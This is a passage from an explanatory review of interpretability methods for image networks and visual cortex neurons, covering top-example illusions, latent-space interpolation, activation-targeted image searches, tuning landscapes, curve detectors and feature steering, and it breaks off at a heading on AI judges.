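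Unusual sentences are also overrepresented at the top of the ranking. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Unusual sentences can't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

Ranking examples separately for each collection probably makes the problem worse. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence in one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other. A top example from one collection can therefore rank in the middle of another. Combining the collections and sampling at equal steps of activation would put all the examples on the same scale.

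Bolukbasi and colleagues also got some more reliable information from the whole activation range. They divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, chance would produce such a trend for about 1.7% of combinations of word and neuron, but they found one for 23% to 30%. Only 1.9% of combinations had a steady trend in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none, so a few neurons do seem to track certain words across the four collections.

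### Would more or better-matched data solve this?

One reply is that the four collections were unusually narrow and that a broader one would avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for its own use of the Pile, a large dataset assembled from many smaller ones. The top examples for each case it studied came from at least two of the smaller datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one type of text.

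Using data similar to the network's or autoencoder's training data helps with coverage. When Paulo and colleagues ran one sparse autoencoder on 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of its features never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to its training data, only 1% never activated. But for features with enough examples, the median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with the web text, so the closer match barely improved the descriptions.

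Even two broad datasets can give different results. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features on the Pile and on C4, another general collection of web text. In one of their tests, the ten best features on each dataset overlapped less than chance would predict. The descriptions stayed similar in wording, however, so this is evidence that the scores are unstable, not that the features' meanings differed.

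A larger dataset doesn't make the top examples more representative either. If the collection with dogs and wheels grew from 10,000 to a million images in the same proportions, it would contain 2,000 wheels, but the top ten would still all be dogs. The extra images would help the other methods more, by filling sparse activation bands and making small clusters easier to find.

The examples should also come from the kind of inputs the explanation is meant to cover. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a map of what an image classifier represents, made from activations for a million random ImageNet training photographs. The people in the map have fairly uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the training data. A sample of that data can't show how the network's units respond to people missing from it. Someone who wants to know how a unit behaves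 on medical scans needs examples from medical scans, even if they differ greatly from the training data.

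## How can a realistic path between two images be built?

A generative model can build a realistic path between two images by turning both into codes, moving in small steps from one code to the other, and turning the code at each step back into an image. The frames usually look far more natural than a pixel-by-pixel fade. But the result depends on the generator, the route between the codes and the choice of endpoints, and each of these can make the unit's response curve misleading.

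### Fading one photograph into another

The simplest path mixes the pixel values of two photographs, x₀ and x₁:

x(s) = (1 − s)·x₀ + s·x₁

At s = 0.5, a dog on grass and a car on a road produce the double exposure described earlier, with a faint dog visible through a faint car.

For a unit in the first layer, this halfway frame adds no information. Before the ReLU, the unit's activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its value at the halfway frame is exactly the average of its values at the two ends. Deeper units combine edges into parts, and the overlapping outlines in the frame create combinations of edges that no ordinary photograph contains. If a deep unit's activation falls at the halfway frame, the cause may be either the fading dog or the overlapping outlines.

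Older morphing software aligns matching points in two images, such as the corners of the eyes, before fading one image into the other, but some pairs, such as a dog and a car, have few matching points. *Speed-Variation Distillation for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that this method often requires someone to mark the points by hand and still leaves ghostly double outlines.

### Interpolating between codes

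An encoder E turns an image into a list of numbers called a code, and a generator G turns a code into an image. To build a path, a researcher encodes both photographs, giving z₀ = E(x₀) and z₁ = E(x₁), and picks a series of codes z(s) between them. The generator turns each code into a frame, x(s) = G(z(s)). The researcher then runs every frame through the network under study and records the unit's activation, a(x(s)).

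Linear interpolation takes the straight line between the codes:

z(s) = (1 − s)·z₀ + s·z₁

Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead. If θ is the angle between the two codes,

z(s) = [sin((1 − s)θ) / sin θ]·z₀ + [sin(sθ) / sin θ]·z₁

The choice matters because many generators learn from codes whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A code with 512 such entries has an average length of about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging two independent codes halves the variance of each entry, so the linear midpoint has a length of about √256, or 16. This is more than nine standard deviations too short, and the generator has had practically no training on codes like it.

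White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, pointed out this problem and proposed the spherical formula, which came from computer animation. Two independent codes with many entries are almost at right angles, so at the midpoint the formula multiplies each by about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which keeps the length at 22.6. In White's examples, only the linear paths had weak images in the middle. For codes only 30 degrees apart, the linear midpoint is 3% too short, so the choice matters most when the endpoints are very different.

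A code of the right length can still produce a poor image. White warns that latent spaces can contain "dead zones", which the generator never learned to use. Spherical interpolation isn't right for every latent space either. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) describes a correction that keeps mixtures of codes within the expected distribution for a wider range of latent spaces. With the model in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), even linear mixtures of the starting noise gave natural images, while the images from comparable older models got worse.

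Mixing latent codes can still produce double exposures. Many codes keep a rough map of the image, with separate numbers for each region, so mixing two codes mixes whatever occupies the same place. *AlignMorph* (2026) attributes ghosting to this when two images have different layouts, and its method matches the parts of the images before mixing them. Choosing images with similar layouts also helps. In *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025), paths between structurally aligned faces stayed plausible throughout, whereas paths between very different images often had incoherent frames.

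### Searching for an image with a chosen activation

Interpolation needs a second photograph, and that photograph determines what changes along the path. The alternative is to start from one image with code z₀ and search for a nearby code that gives a chosen activation. If f(x) is the unit's activation for image x and a is the target, the search looks for the code z that minimises

(f(G(z)) − a)² + λ·‖z − z₀‖²

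The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original code. Repeating the search for targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 gives a series of images with falling activation.

The weight λ sets the balance between reaching the target activation and staying close to the original image. Suppose the activation rises at a constant rate of g per unit of distance in its steepest direction. The best code then lies along that direction and achieves a fraction g²/(g² + λ) of the requested change. With λ = g²/9, a search that starts at an activation of 8 with a target of 2 stops at 2.6. A larger λ would keep the image closer to the original but miss the target by more.

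A curve of activation against target provides almost no information about the unit, since the researcher chose the targets. The images are more informative. They show a change that is enough to move the activation by the requested amount, though other changes might work equally well.

This approach grew out of feature visualization that searches the codes of a deep generator network. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) maximised f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ and limited each entry of the code to a range based on real photographs, which improved the images substantially. The formula above replaces the maximum with a target and measures distance from the code of a real photograph instead of from zero.

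Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, used a target in this way to explain networks that output a single number, such as an estimated age. Their search stops once the output is within 0.05 of the target. It measures distance by summing the absolute changes in the code, which favours changing only a few entries. They found that different features changed in different parts of the output range. This suggests that a search for the maximum alone would miss some of what the network uses.

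In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) applied the idea to hidden units. They found inputs that make Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise, reproduce a real photograph, then adjusted those inputs to raise or lower one unit's activation. One unit that earlier researchers had linked to the class "fiddler crab" turned out to respond to sand.

Searching separately for every image is slow. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a latent space in which images that strongly raise a unit's activation gather around one point and images that strongly lower it gather around another. Moving a new image's code towards either point then changes the activation without a search. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one on seven regions of the human visual cortex, using a model to predict the brain's responses.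 The new method lowered the response in all seven regions when that was the aim, whereas the earlier method raised it in four. The new method was no better overall at raising responses, with higher values in three regions, lower values in three and a tie in one.

### Generators and encoders in 2025 and 2026

An encoder for image paths must keep enough detail to reproduce the endpoints. It must also arrange its codes by content, so that a code halfway between two others represents a sensible image. These requirements can conflict. The older standard, SD-VAE, is the encoder and decoder inside Stable Diffusion, and it was trained only to compress and restore images.

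In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead took encoders that other researchers had trained to recognise image content, left them unchanged, and trained a decoder to turn their codes back into images. The table compares their results. FID measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a standard classifier computes, so lower is better. Class accuracy is how often a simple classifier correctly identifies an ImageNet photograph's class from its code.

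| Encoder | FID of reconstructed photographs | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |

SD-VAE codes reveal little about image content in this test, which may help explain why mixing them resembles mixing pixels. MAE gave the best reconstructions, but DINOv2 gave the best newly generated images, with an FID of 1.51, or 1.13 with a technique that steers generation towards better images. A path might therefore reproduce its two end images more faithfully with MAE and have more sensible images in between with DINOv2. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, because they scored reconstructions and newly generated images rather than frames halfway between two photographs.

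The decoder also has to handle codes that don't correspond to any real photograph. Zheng and colleagues added noise to the codes during training so that their decoder could handle generated codes. This could help with interpolated codes too.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to recover lost detail. *DecQ* (2026) argues that codes from unchanged recognition encoders don't hold enough information to restore an image fully, and adds codes for fine detail. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gets better reconstructions by combining the encoder's last several layers instead of using only the final one. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026), a better decoder improved the generated images without any change to the codes.

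These systems depend on an encoder trained on suitable images, which may not exist for a specialised field. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (Balmaseda, Lin and Yang, 2026) trained one model from scratch, without labels, to both encode and generate images. The model's best FID was 3.47, and the paper shows interpolations between the codes of real photographs. The model encodes a whole image as a single vector trained to ignore differences in appearance and layout, so the generator has to supply those details. That could be a serious drawback when explaining a unit that responds to texture or position.

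### When the endpoints change

Encoding a photograph and decoding it again rarely returns exactly the same image. Without an encoder, finding the code is harder because it requires a search. Egan, Zhang and Shen (2018), in *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried this with 100 images from their own generator, so an exact code existed for each. Ordinary gradient descent recovered only 41 of the codes to within an average squared error of 0.1 per entry, compared with about 2 for two unrelated codes. Replacing entries that had drifted to unlikely values with new random ones raised the number to 91. Real photographs are harder, since the generator may have no exact code for them.

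If a unit's activation is 9 for the original photograph and 7.5 for its reconstruction, encoding has lowered it by 1.5 before the path begins. The response curve should start from the reconstruction, with the original's activation marked beside it. If the difference is large compared with the change in activation along the path, a different encoder or photograph would be better.

### When several properties change together

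A path from a smiling face to a serious one may also change the person's apparent sex. This happened when White subtracted the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones to get a "smile" direction. In the CelebA photographs used, about 53% of women were smiling but only 40% of men, so removing a smile also made the face look more masculine. Repeating photographs until the groups were balanced removed the effect. Balancing also separated smiling from having an open mouth, even though three quarters of the smiling faces had open mouths.

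Balancing requires labels for every property that might interfere, and White describes a case without them. A direction meant to make images sharper also made them brighter, apparently because people had been more likely to label dark photographs as blurry. White solved this by blurring a set of photographs with software and comparing their codes with those of the originals, so that blur was the only difference.

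Newer generators can edit named properties directly. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that lets the user switch a concept on or off while it preserves the rest of the image. But the model is designed to respect correlations between features, so properties that usually occur together may still change together. A researcher should check for this by measuring the other properties in each frame.

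### When different paths join the same photographs

Two photographs don't determine the path between them. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, compared several routes through the noisy images that Stable Diffusion uses while generating. Their own route relies on the score, which is the direction in which the model would change a noisy image to make it more likely. Realistic changes to an image barely alter the score, while changes that make it unrealistic alter it a lot. They therefore start with a spherical path and adjust its frames to minimise

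Σ ‖score(xᵢ₊₁) − score(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the noisy version of frame i.

They measured how realistic the paths between pairs of different objects were. They also used video to test how close each path came to a correct answer, taking the first and third of three consecutive frames as endpoints and comparing the middle of the path with the real second frame. The table shows the video results for 56 clips of people. Perceptual error is designed to reflect how different two images look.

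| Route | FID, different objects | Pixel error, video | Perceptual error, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 118.9 | 0.0046 | 0.38 |
| Spherical | 49.0 | 0.0061 | 0.32 |
| Through the most likely images | 38.1 | 0.0034 | 0.18 |
| Smallest change in score | 36.0 | 0.0020 | 0.17 |

The linear route had a lower pixel error than the spherical one even though its frames looked worse, probably because a blurry average is rarely far from the correct value at any one pixel. The route through the most likely images was nearly as good as the best one, but it smoothed away fine detail, such as ripples on water. If a unit responds to fine texture, this smoothing could create an artificial dip in the middle of its response curve. Consecutive video frames are also much more alike than images of a dog and a car, which have no correct middle frame for comparison.

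Even the straight line between two images is not unique. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) uses the fact that Stable Diffusion's output does not depend on the order of the vectors that describe an image's content. Reordering them does not change the endpoint, but it does change which vectors the interpolation mixes, and therefore the frames in between.

It is better to build several different paths between the two images, preferably with different generators, and plot the unit's response along each. If the response drops on every path as the muzzle disappears, that is better evidence that the unit responds to the muzzle than a drop on one path.

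The spacing of the frames also affects the activation curve. If most of the visible change happens between frames 10 and 11 of 20, a unit that responds steadily to that change will seem to have a sharp threshold. Plotting activation against the total perceptual change so far, instead of the frame number, removes much of this distortion. Using more frames also helps, although the error bound for sampled paths gives little information about images away from the path.

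### When the generator and the unit disagree

A generator may be unable to produce what the unit responds to. The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 produced poor images of faces, and its images tended to get worse the more the network under study differed from the one whose features the generator had learned to decode. Augustin and colleagues note that their search can find a problem only if the diffusion model can generate it. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) warns that unfamiliar images may be reconstructed with distorted colours. If a unit responds to a fine weave that the generator blurs, its activation will be low along the whole path, and a viewer may conclude that the unit does not respond to clothing.

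To check for this, a researcher can encode and decode a few dozen photographs from across the unit's activation range. If the activations of the reconstructions closely follow those of the originals, the generator preserves the features the unit responds to. If the strongest examples lose most of their activation, the researcher should either use a generator trained on more suitable images or use real photographs for that unit.

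A frame can also fail in the opposite way, by looking real to people but affecting the network unnaturally. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that changing the pixels of a real photograph to raise an activation can easily produce an adversarial image. Searching through codes makes this harder because the generator has to produce the image, but some codes still leave the search a lot of freedom. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, an SD-VAE code has 4,096 numbers, while a DINOv2 code of the kind Zheng and colleagues use has 196,608, as many as the image itself.

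Interpolation carries less of this risk than a search, because it doesn't use the unit's gradient to choose the frames. With either method, the researcher can compare each frame's activations with those of the most similar real photographs. The layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues used for synthesised images would also work. A frame is suspect, even if it looks natural, when its activations in the earlier layers resemble those of real photographs less than the photographs' activations resemble one another.

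### From a dog on grass to a car on a road

Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 for a photograph of a dog on grass and 1 for one of a car on a road. A researcher builds a path of twenty realistic frames between the two photographs. The activation stays near 9 for the first eight frames, falls to 2 over the next four, and then levels off. Over those four frames, the dog's muzzle flattens into a car bonnet, so most viewers would probably conclude that the unit detects dogs.

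But the last of the grass turns into tarmac in the same four frames. Green becomes grey, fine texture becomes smooth, and curved edges become straight, so the curve fits a unit that responds to any of these.

Changing the animal and the ground separately requires two more images, a dog on a road and a car on grass. The table shows four possible units that respond the same way to the original photographs.

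| What the unit responds to | Dog on grass | Dog on road | Car on grass | Car on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the dog | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Mostly the grass | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Only both together | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two new images distinguish all four. They also show why changing one property from a single starting point isn't enough. For the unit that responds to either a dog or grass, replacing only one of them in the image of the dog on grass has no effect, which would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Also starting from the car on a road shows that both matter, because adding either the dog or the grass raises the activation from 1 to 9.

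If the unit responds mostly to the grass, the researcher can build a new path that keeps the dog fixed while the ground changes from grass to tarmac. Grass has several properties, so further paths could turn the grass yellow without changing its texture, or replace it with a smooth green carpet. A high activation for yellow grass and a low one for the carpet would suggest that the unit responds to texture.

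The number of combinations doubles with each added two-valued property, so five properties give 32 images. Changing each property alone in both original photographs takes only 12 images, including the originals, but can miss effects that depend on three or more properties. Where real photographs of a combination exist, such as dogs on roads, they can be used to check the generator. If the unit's activation is near 7 for the real photographs but 3 for the generated dog on a road, the generated image has probably changed something besides the ground.

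## What do measured response curves reveal about a unit?

An extreme example shows one peak in a unit's response, but not how steeply the response falls around that peak or whether there are other peaks. Neuroscientists study both with tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as one property of an image changes, such as the angle of a bar. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, tested the idea that each tuning curve is a slice through a much larger surface, the tuning landscape, which assigns a response to every possible image.

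### A map around the preferred image

Wang and Ponce recorded from three areas of monkey visual cortex: V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins; V4, an intermediate area; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later one. In each session they chose one recording site, either a single cell or a small cluster of cells. They then searched an image generator's 4,096-dimensional latent space for the image that made the site fire fastest, using the firing rate to guide each step.

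The search produced a series of codes leading up to the peak. Wang and Ponce found the three directions in which these codes varied most and used them to define a hemisphere of new codes centred on the peak. They generated an image at each point of a regular grid on the hemisphere, showed the images to the monkey, and fitted a smooth surface to the recorded firing rates. They used a hemisphere instead of a flat sheet because changing the length of a code in this generator mostly changes the image's contrast.

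In a second paper, Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, analysed 90 of these maps using level sets. The level set for a response c is the set of all images that produce exactly that response:

{x : f(x) = c}

On a two-dimensional map, level sets are like the contour lines of a hill. Just below an isolated peak, the contour is a single ring. Further down, the ring may run off the edge of the map and become an open line, or a second ring may appear around another peak. For example, if a second peak reaches 60% of the response range, there may be one ring at 65%, but there will be at least two separate contours just below 60%.

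Wang and Ponce drew contours on each response map at 21 evenly spaced levels and recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single ring. This level tended to be lower in later brain areas, with a rank correlation of −0.565. Maps from IT more often had one sharp, isolated peak, while those from V1 more often had several peaks within a region of high response. The same analysis of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images gave a similar correlation with layer depth, −0.589.

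The preferred image alone doesn't show whether a site's response landscape has a sharp peak or several peaks. If the peak is sharp, the image is a good guide to what produces strong responses nearby, but small departures from it greatly change the response. When a site has several peaks, quite different images on the same map can produce responses almost as strong.

### Different images with the same response

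A level set also shows which image changes leave a cell's response the same. In one session, a search guided by responses at a site in IT arrived at a round, reddish-pink object. The contour at 80% of the maximum response formed a ring around this peak, and the images along it showed an object of roughly the same shape in every hue of the colour wheel. The site also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less strongly than to the peak image.

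The ring shows that the unit also responds when the object is not pink, although the preferred image alone would suggest a detector for pink balls. Changing the colour lowers the response by about a fifth of the maximum, and the drop is similar whichever other colour the object has.

Such a clear case was unusual. For most of the level sets, Wang and Ponce could not easily describe in words how the images changed. They suggest this is because a cell responds to several features at once, so more of one can make up for less of another. Any smooth, isolated peak on a map has rings around it, so a ring is informative only when the images along it differ in a way that people can recognise.

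Even then, the ring is a small part of the full level set. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a level set normally has 4,095 dimensions, and the ring has one.

### Steep and flat directions

An artificial network can process far more images than a monkey can view, so Wang and Ponce explored its level sets beyond a single hemisphere. They took 60 units from each of six layers of the robust ResNet-50 and searched for codes z that minimised

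|f(G(z)) − c| + β·D(G(z), x\*)

Here G is the generator, c is the target activation, and D is the perceptual distance from the unit's peak image x\*. With a positive β, this is much like the earlier search for a nearby image with a chosen activation, while a negative β makes it a search for the farthest such image.

Near the peaks of units in the second-to-last layer, the farthest image at a given activation was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest, so activation fell at a broadly similar rate in every direction. The ratio was much larger for units in the middle layers because their activation fell steeply in some directions and barely changed in others.

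For a late unit, the response curve along one image path away from the peak may be a fair guide to the curves along other paths, at least over short distances. The choice of path may matter more for a middle unit, because two paths from the same photograph could produce a steep curve and a nearly flat one.

Wang and Ponce also compared searches from the peak with searches from random codes. The random starts led to images that had the same activation but were much farther from the original peak, especially in late layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that these units have several peaks with no ridge of equally high activation between them. The conclusion depends on their assumption that a search can reach every part of a connected level set. If searches from the peak sometimes got stuck, some of the seemingly separate peaks could be connected.

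The result suggests that the maps from IT may miss peaks, because a unit with one isolated peak on a two-dimensional map can have others elsewhere in the latent space.

### How the starting point changes the curve

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured one-dimensional response curves with BigGAN, a more photorealistic generator. After each search for a preferred image, they moved from the final code along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions, adjusting the step sizes so that the visible change was similar in each.

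Fifty-five experiments measured response curves along a total of 1,088 directions. The response changed significantly along 445 of them, compared with about 11 expected by chance at the significance threshold. The shape of these curves depended on whether the search had raised the firing rate.

| Result of the search | Directions with a significant effect | Bell-shaped | Ramp-shaped | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
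| Firing rate rose strongly | 342 | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| Firing rate did not rise strongly | 103 | 25% | 36% | 39% |

According to Wang and Ponce, a ramp-shaped response curve is often one side of a hill. Suppose a cell's response at distance x from its peak is e^(−x²/2). A path from x = −1 to x = 1 gives responses of 0.61, 1 and 0.61, which form a bell. A path from x = 1 to x = 3 gives 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, a steady decline. Someone who saw only the second curve might think the cell simply responds more strongly when an image has more of some property.

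The two rows come from different sessions, so the experiment is not a perfect test of this explanation. Sites where the search failed may also have had different or noisier responses. Measuring curves from two starting points for the same cell would separate these possibilities.

The choice of generator also affected the preferred image. In the same study, BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass for one IT site, while an older, less realistic generator produced a brown curved surface. Both images evoked about the same firing rate and shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck, so either image alone would have been a misleading summary.

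### A detector for curves

When researchers already have a good idea of what a unit responds to, they can vary that property much more precisely. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1. Each seemed to respond to curved lines at a different orientation. The researchers examined unit 379 in the most detail.

The unit clearly didn't need a clock to activate, although many of its top photographs showed clocks and a viewer could easily have taken it for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings activated the unit far more than typical photographs did, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average.

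Each curve detector's activation followed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. In photographs, curves about 45 degrees away from unit 379's preferred orientation gave activations near zero before the ReLU, and curves further away gave the most negative activations. Changes in radius affected the unit much less. It even responded weakly to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. Colour and brightness made little difference.

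Cammarata and colleagues gradually changed drawings of sharp angles into smooth arcs. The unit's strongest activation rose with each step toward a rounder shape. This is good evidence that the unit responds to curvature, and not just to any line at the right orientation.

The curves were not smooth everywhere, because some barely visible changes in orientation or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A path with widely spaced frames could miss these jumps, and its curve would look smoother than the unit's actual response.

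To check whether the drawings reflected the unit's behaviour on photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 dataset images, taken from bands across the whole activation range, by hand without seeing their activations. Strong activations mostly went with clear curves, mid-range ones with weaker versions of those curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned, and strongly negative ones with curves facing another way.

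The unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by how much they contributed to the unit's average activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, partly because visualizations of what had driven the unit showed faint curves in many of the remaining images. These faint curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because the visualizations use the connections that feed a curve detector and so would tend to contain curves whenever the unit is active.

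Response curves can also mislead when the researcher varies the wrong property. In a later layer, one unit responded to upward-facing curves but also to curves at two other angles. Dataset photographs showing the tops of cups and pans from an angle explained the extra responses. The unit was closer to a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, which the flat drawings could not represent.

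Detailed curves also help check an explanation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes curve detectors that researchers built by hand from their understanding of the real ones. The artificial units responded in about the same way as the real ones across a range of orientations and radii. Matching only the top images would have been a much easier test, since units with very different tolerances could pass it.

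### A dip between two high scores

Two inputs can score highly for reasons that don't carry over to the images between them. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) showed this for image encoders in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*. They measured how similar an image's whole embedding (the encoder's code for the image) was to a target, such as the embedding of the caption "a photo of a irish water spaniel", rather than the activation of a single unit.

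The search started with a white canvas and tried 50,000 random changes to single colour values, keeping only those that raised the image's similarity to an ImageNet caption. The final images looked almost blank, with less than 1% of the values changed on average. For the encoder CLIP, their average similarity to the captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the right class and 0.18 for the blank canvas.

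Gupta and colleagues then faded each optimised image into a matching photograph, pixel by pixel, at 100 evenly spaced levels, for 1,000 targets in each of three settings. The similarity often fell sharply as the photograph began to appear, then recovered as the blend approached the photograph. Some blends scored lower than both endpoints, which someone who had seen only the endpoints and their scores would have had no reason to expect.

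The researchers take the dip as evidence that the optimised images lie in isolated pockets, away from natural images. A dip along one straight path doesn't establish this, because another path might keep the similarity high. Pixel blending itself also creates unnatural images. Halfway along, the photograph is washed out and the coloured dots have lost half their contrast, and either change could lower the score. Fading the same photograph into a plain white canvas would show how much of the dip comes from the washed-out photograph.

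A single unit could behave differently from the whole embedding along the same path. The experiment is still a reason for caution when interpolating from a synthesised image to a real one, because a dip midway along the path may reflect how the synthesised image fools the network rather than what the unit normally responds to.

### Cells with two meaningful ends

The lowest activations of unit 379 came from curves facing the wrong way, not from blank or random images. Recent recordings suggest that many cells in the visual cortex also respond least to specific visual features. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded from 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys viewed natural images. They trained networks called digital twins to predict each cell's responses, kept the 443 V1 cells and 205 V4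 cells with the most accurate predictions, and ran 1.2 million photographs through those cells' twins.

Many cells already fired at a moderate rate when the screen was grey, so an image could either raise or lower their activity. For these cells, the least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did. Other cells were nearly silent by default, so their firing could hardly fall further, and the twins could not reliably predict which images would produce their weakest responses.

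Karantzas and colleagues then tested how well a V4 cell's most and least activating images predict its responses to other images. They measured how similar each of about 200,000 rendered images was to these two extremes, and fitted a linear formula that predicted the response from the two similarities. For cells with a meaningful low end of their response range, the formula explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. Replacing only one extreme also made the predictions worse.

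Both ends therefore carry information, but 77% of the variation remains unexplained, probably because two similarity scores and a linear formula are too simple to describe the cells. Noise in the recordings can't directly account for it, because the responses in this test were the twins' predictions.

*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) tested the low end of the response range in live recordings from monkey V4. The researchers used models of the cells to choose the ten images with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest out of 500,000, then showed them to the monkeys. For a typical cell, the median response to the "preferred" images exceeded 98.5% of its responses to random photographs, while the median response to the "anti-preferred" images exceeded only 5.5%. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than a blank grey screen.

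A cell's preferred images gave little indication of what its anti-preferred images would look like, and Karantzas and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the two. If an explanation shows only the preferred images, a viewer therefore can't work out the anti-preferred ones by imagining the opposite.

For most V4 cells, words can describe the images at both ends of the response range. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what each cell's 15 most and 15 least activating photographs had in common, then generated new images from the descriptions and tested them on digital twins of the cells. With the high-end descriptions, the twins predicted responses above the 95th percentile for 96.1% of V4 cells. With the low-end descriptions, they predicted responses below the 5th percentile for 97.6%. In V1, the low-end descriptions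 worked for only 56% of cells. The tests covered only the two extremes, so a description could pass without showing how the cell responds between them.

Gondur and colleagues found that the two ends of a response curve can together be a good basis for predicting the rest. They trained small networks to imitate their V4 models using different sets of images. With fewer than 5,000 training images, networks trained on images from both ends predicted responses to random photographs better than networks trained on a random set. Images from around the median worked poorly on their own. With more training data, the random set eventually did best. The researchers had also replaced a tenth of each set of extremes with random images.

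People also did a version of the reference-and-query task, with feedback after every choice. They saw 36 reference images from the top, 36 from the bottom, 18 from each end, or none. For ten V4 models, people did best with references from both ends, while references from only one end were about as helpful as none. For ten units in ResNet-50, people did about as well with only top images as with images from both ends. Participants who saw both ends had the same number of references as those who saw one end, so the benefit for the V4 models can't be due to seeing more images.

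The same study produced a response curve made entirely of existing images. Gondur and colleagues linked each of 30 million images, mostly photographs, to its 1,000 most similar neighbours, then moved from neighbour to neighbour between a V4 model's anti-preferred and preferred images. Using existing images avoids the generator's errors, though neighbouring photographs can still differ in several ways at once. The curve will also rise because of how the path is chosen if each step goes to the neighbour with the highest response, as in the researchers' usual search. The participants saw only the separate reference images, and none of the other studies tested whether a response curve helps people understand a unit.

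## Does showing how activation changes improve understanding?

In several experiments, viewers learned something from seeing an image change as a model's response rose or fell. How much they learned depended on the quality of the edits and on what the researchers compared the edits with. The closest test for hidden units, from 2026, used an AI model as the viewer.

### Turning one feature down and up

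Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, explain a sparse autoencoder feature by changing its strength inside an image encoder and decoding the result as a picture. The encoder divides each photograph into a grid of 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 1,024 numbers, h. If the feature has activation z at a patch and direction w, the edited list is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

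The multiplier γ controls how much of the feature the patch contains. A value of 1 leaves the patch unchanged, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. If z is 5, for example, setting γ to 0 subtracts 5w from the list and setting it to 2 adds 5w.

The formula keeps the patch's original numbers and adds only the difference that changing the feature's activation makes to the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Using the changed reconstruction itself would be simpler, but the reconstruction is imperfect, so the picture would also contain errors unrelated to the feature.

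Gu and colleagues edit the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation in the image, and always at least four patches. The encoder's last layer processes the result, and a decoder like those in the representation autoencoders described earlier turns it into an image. The viewer can then compare a version with less of the feature to one with more.

One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers in bird photographs. The examples with high and low activations did not show whether what mattered was the tail's colour, its pose, or the bird being in flight. In the edited images, the tail turned whiter as the feature's activation increased, which suggests that colour mattered.

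Because the formula multiplies by z, no value of γ changes a patch where the feature is inactive. The method therefore can't build a path from a photograph that doesn't activate the feature to one that does.

### Testing the edits with an AI judge

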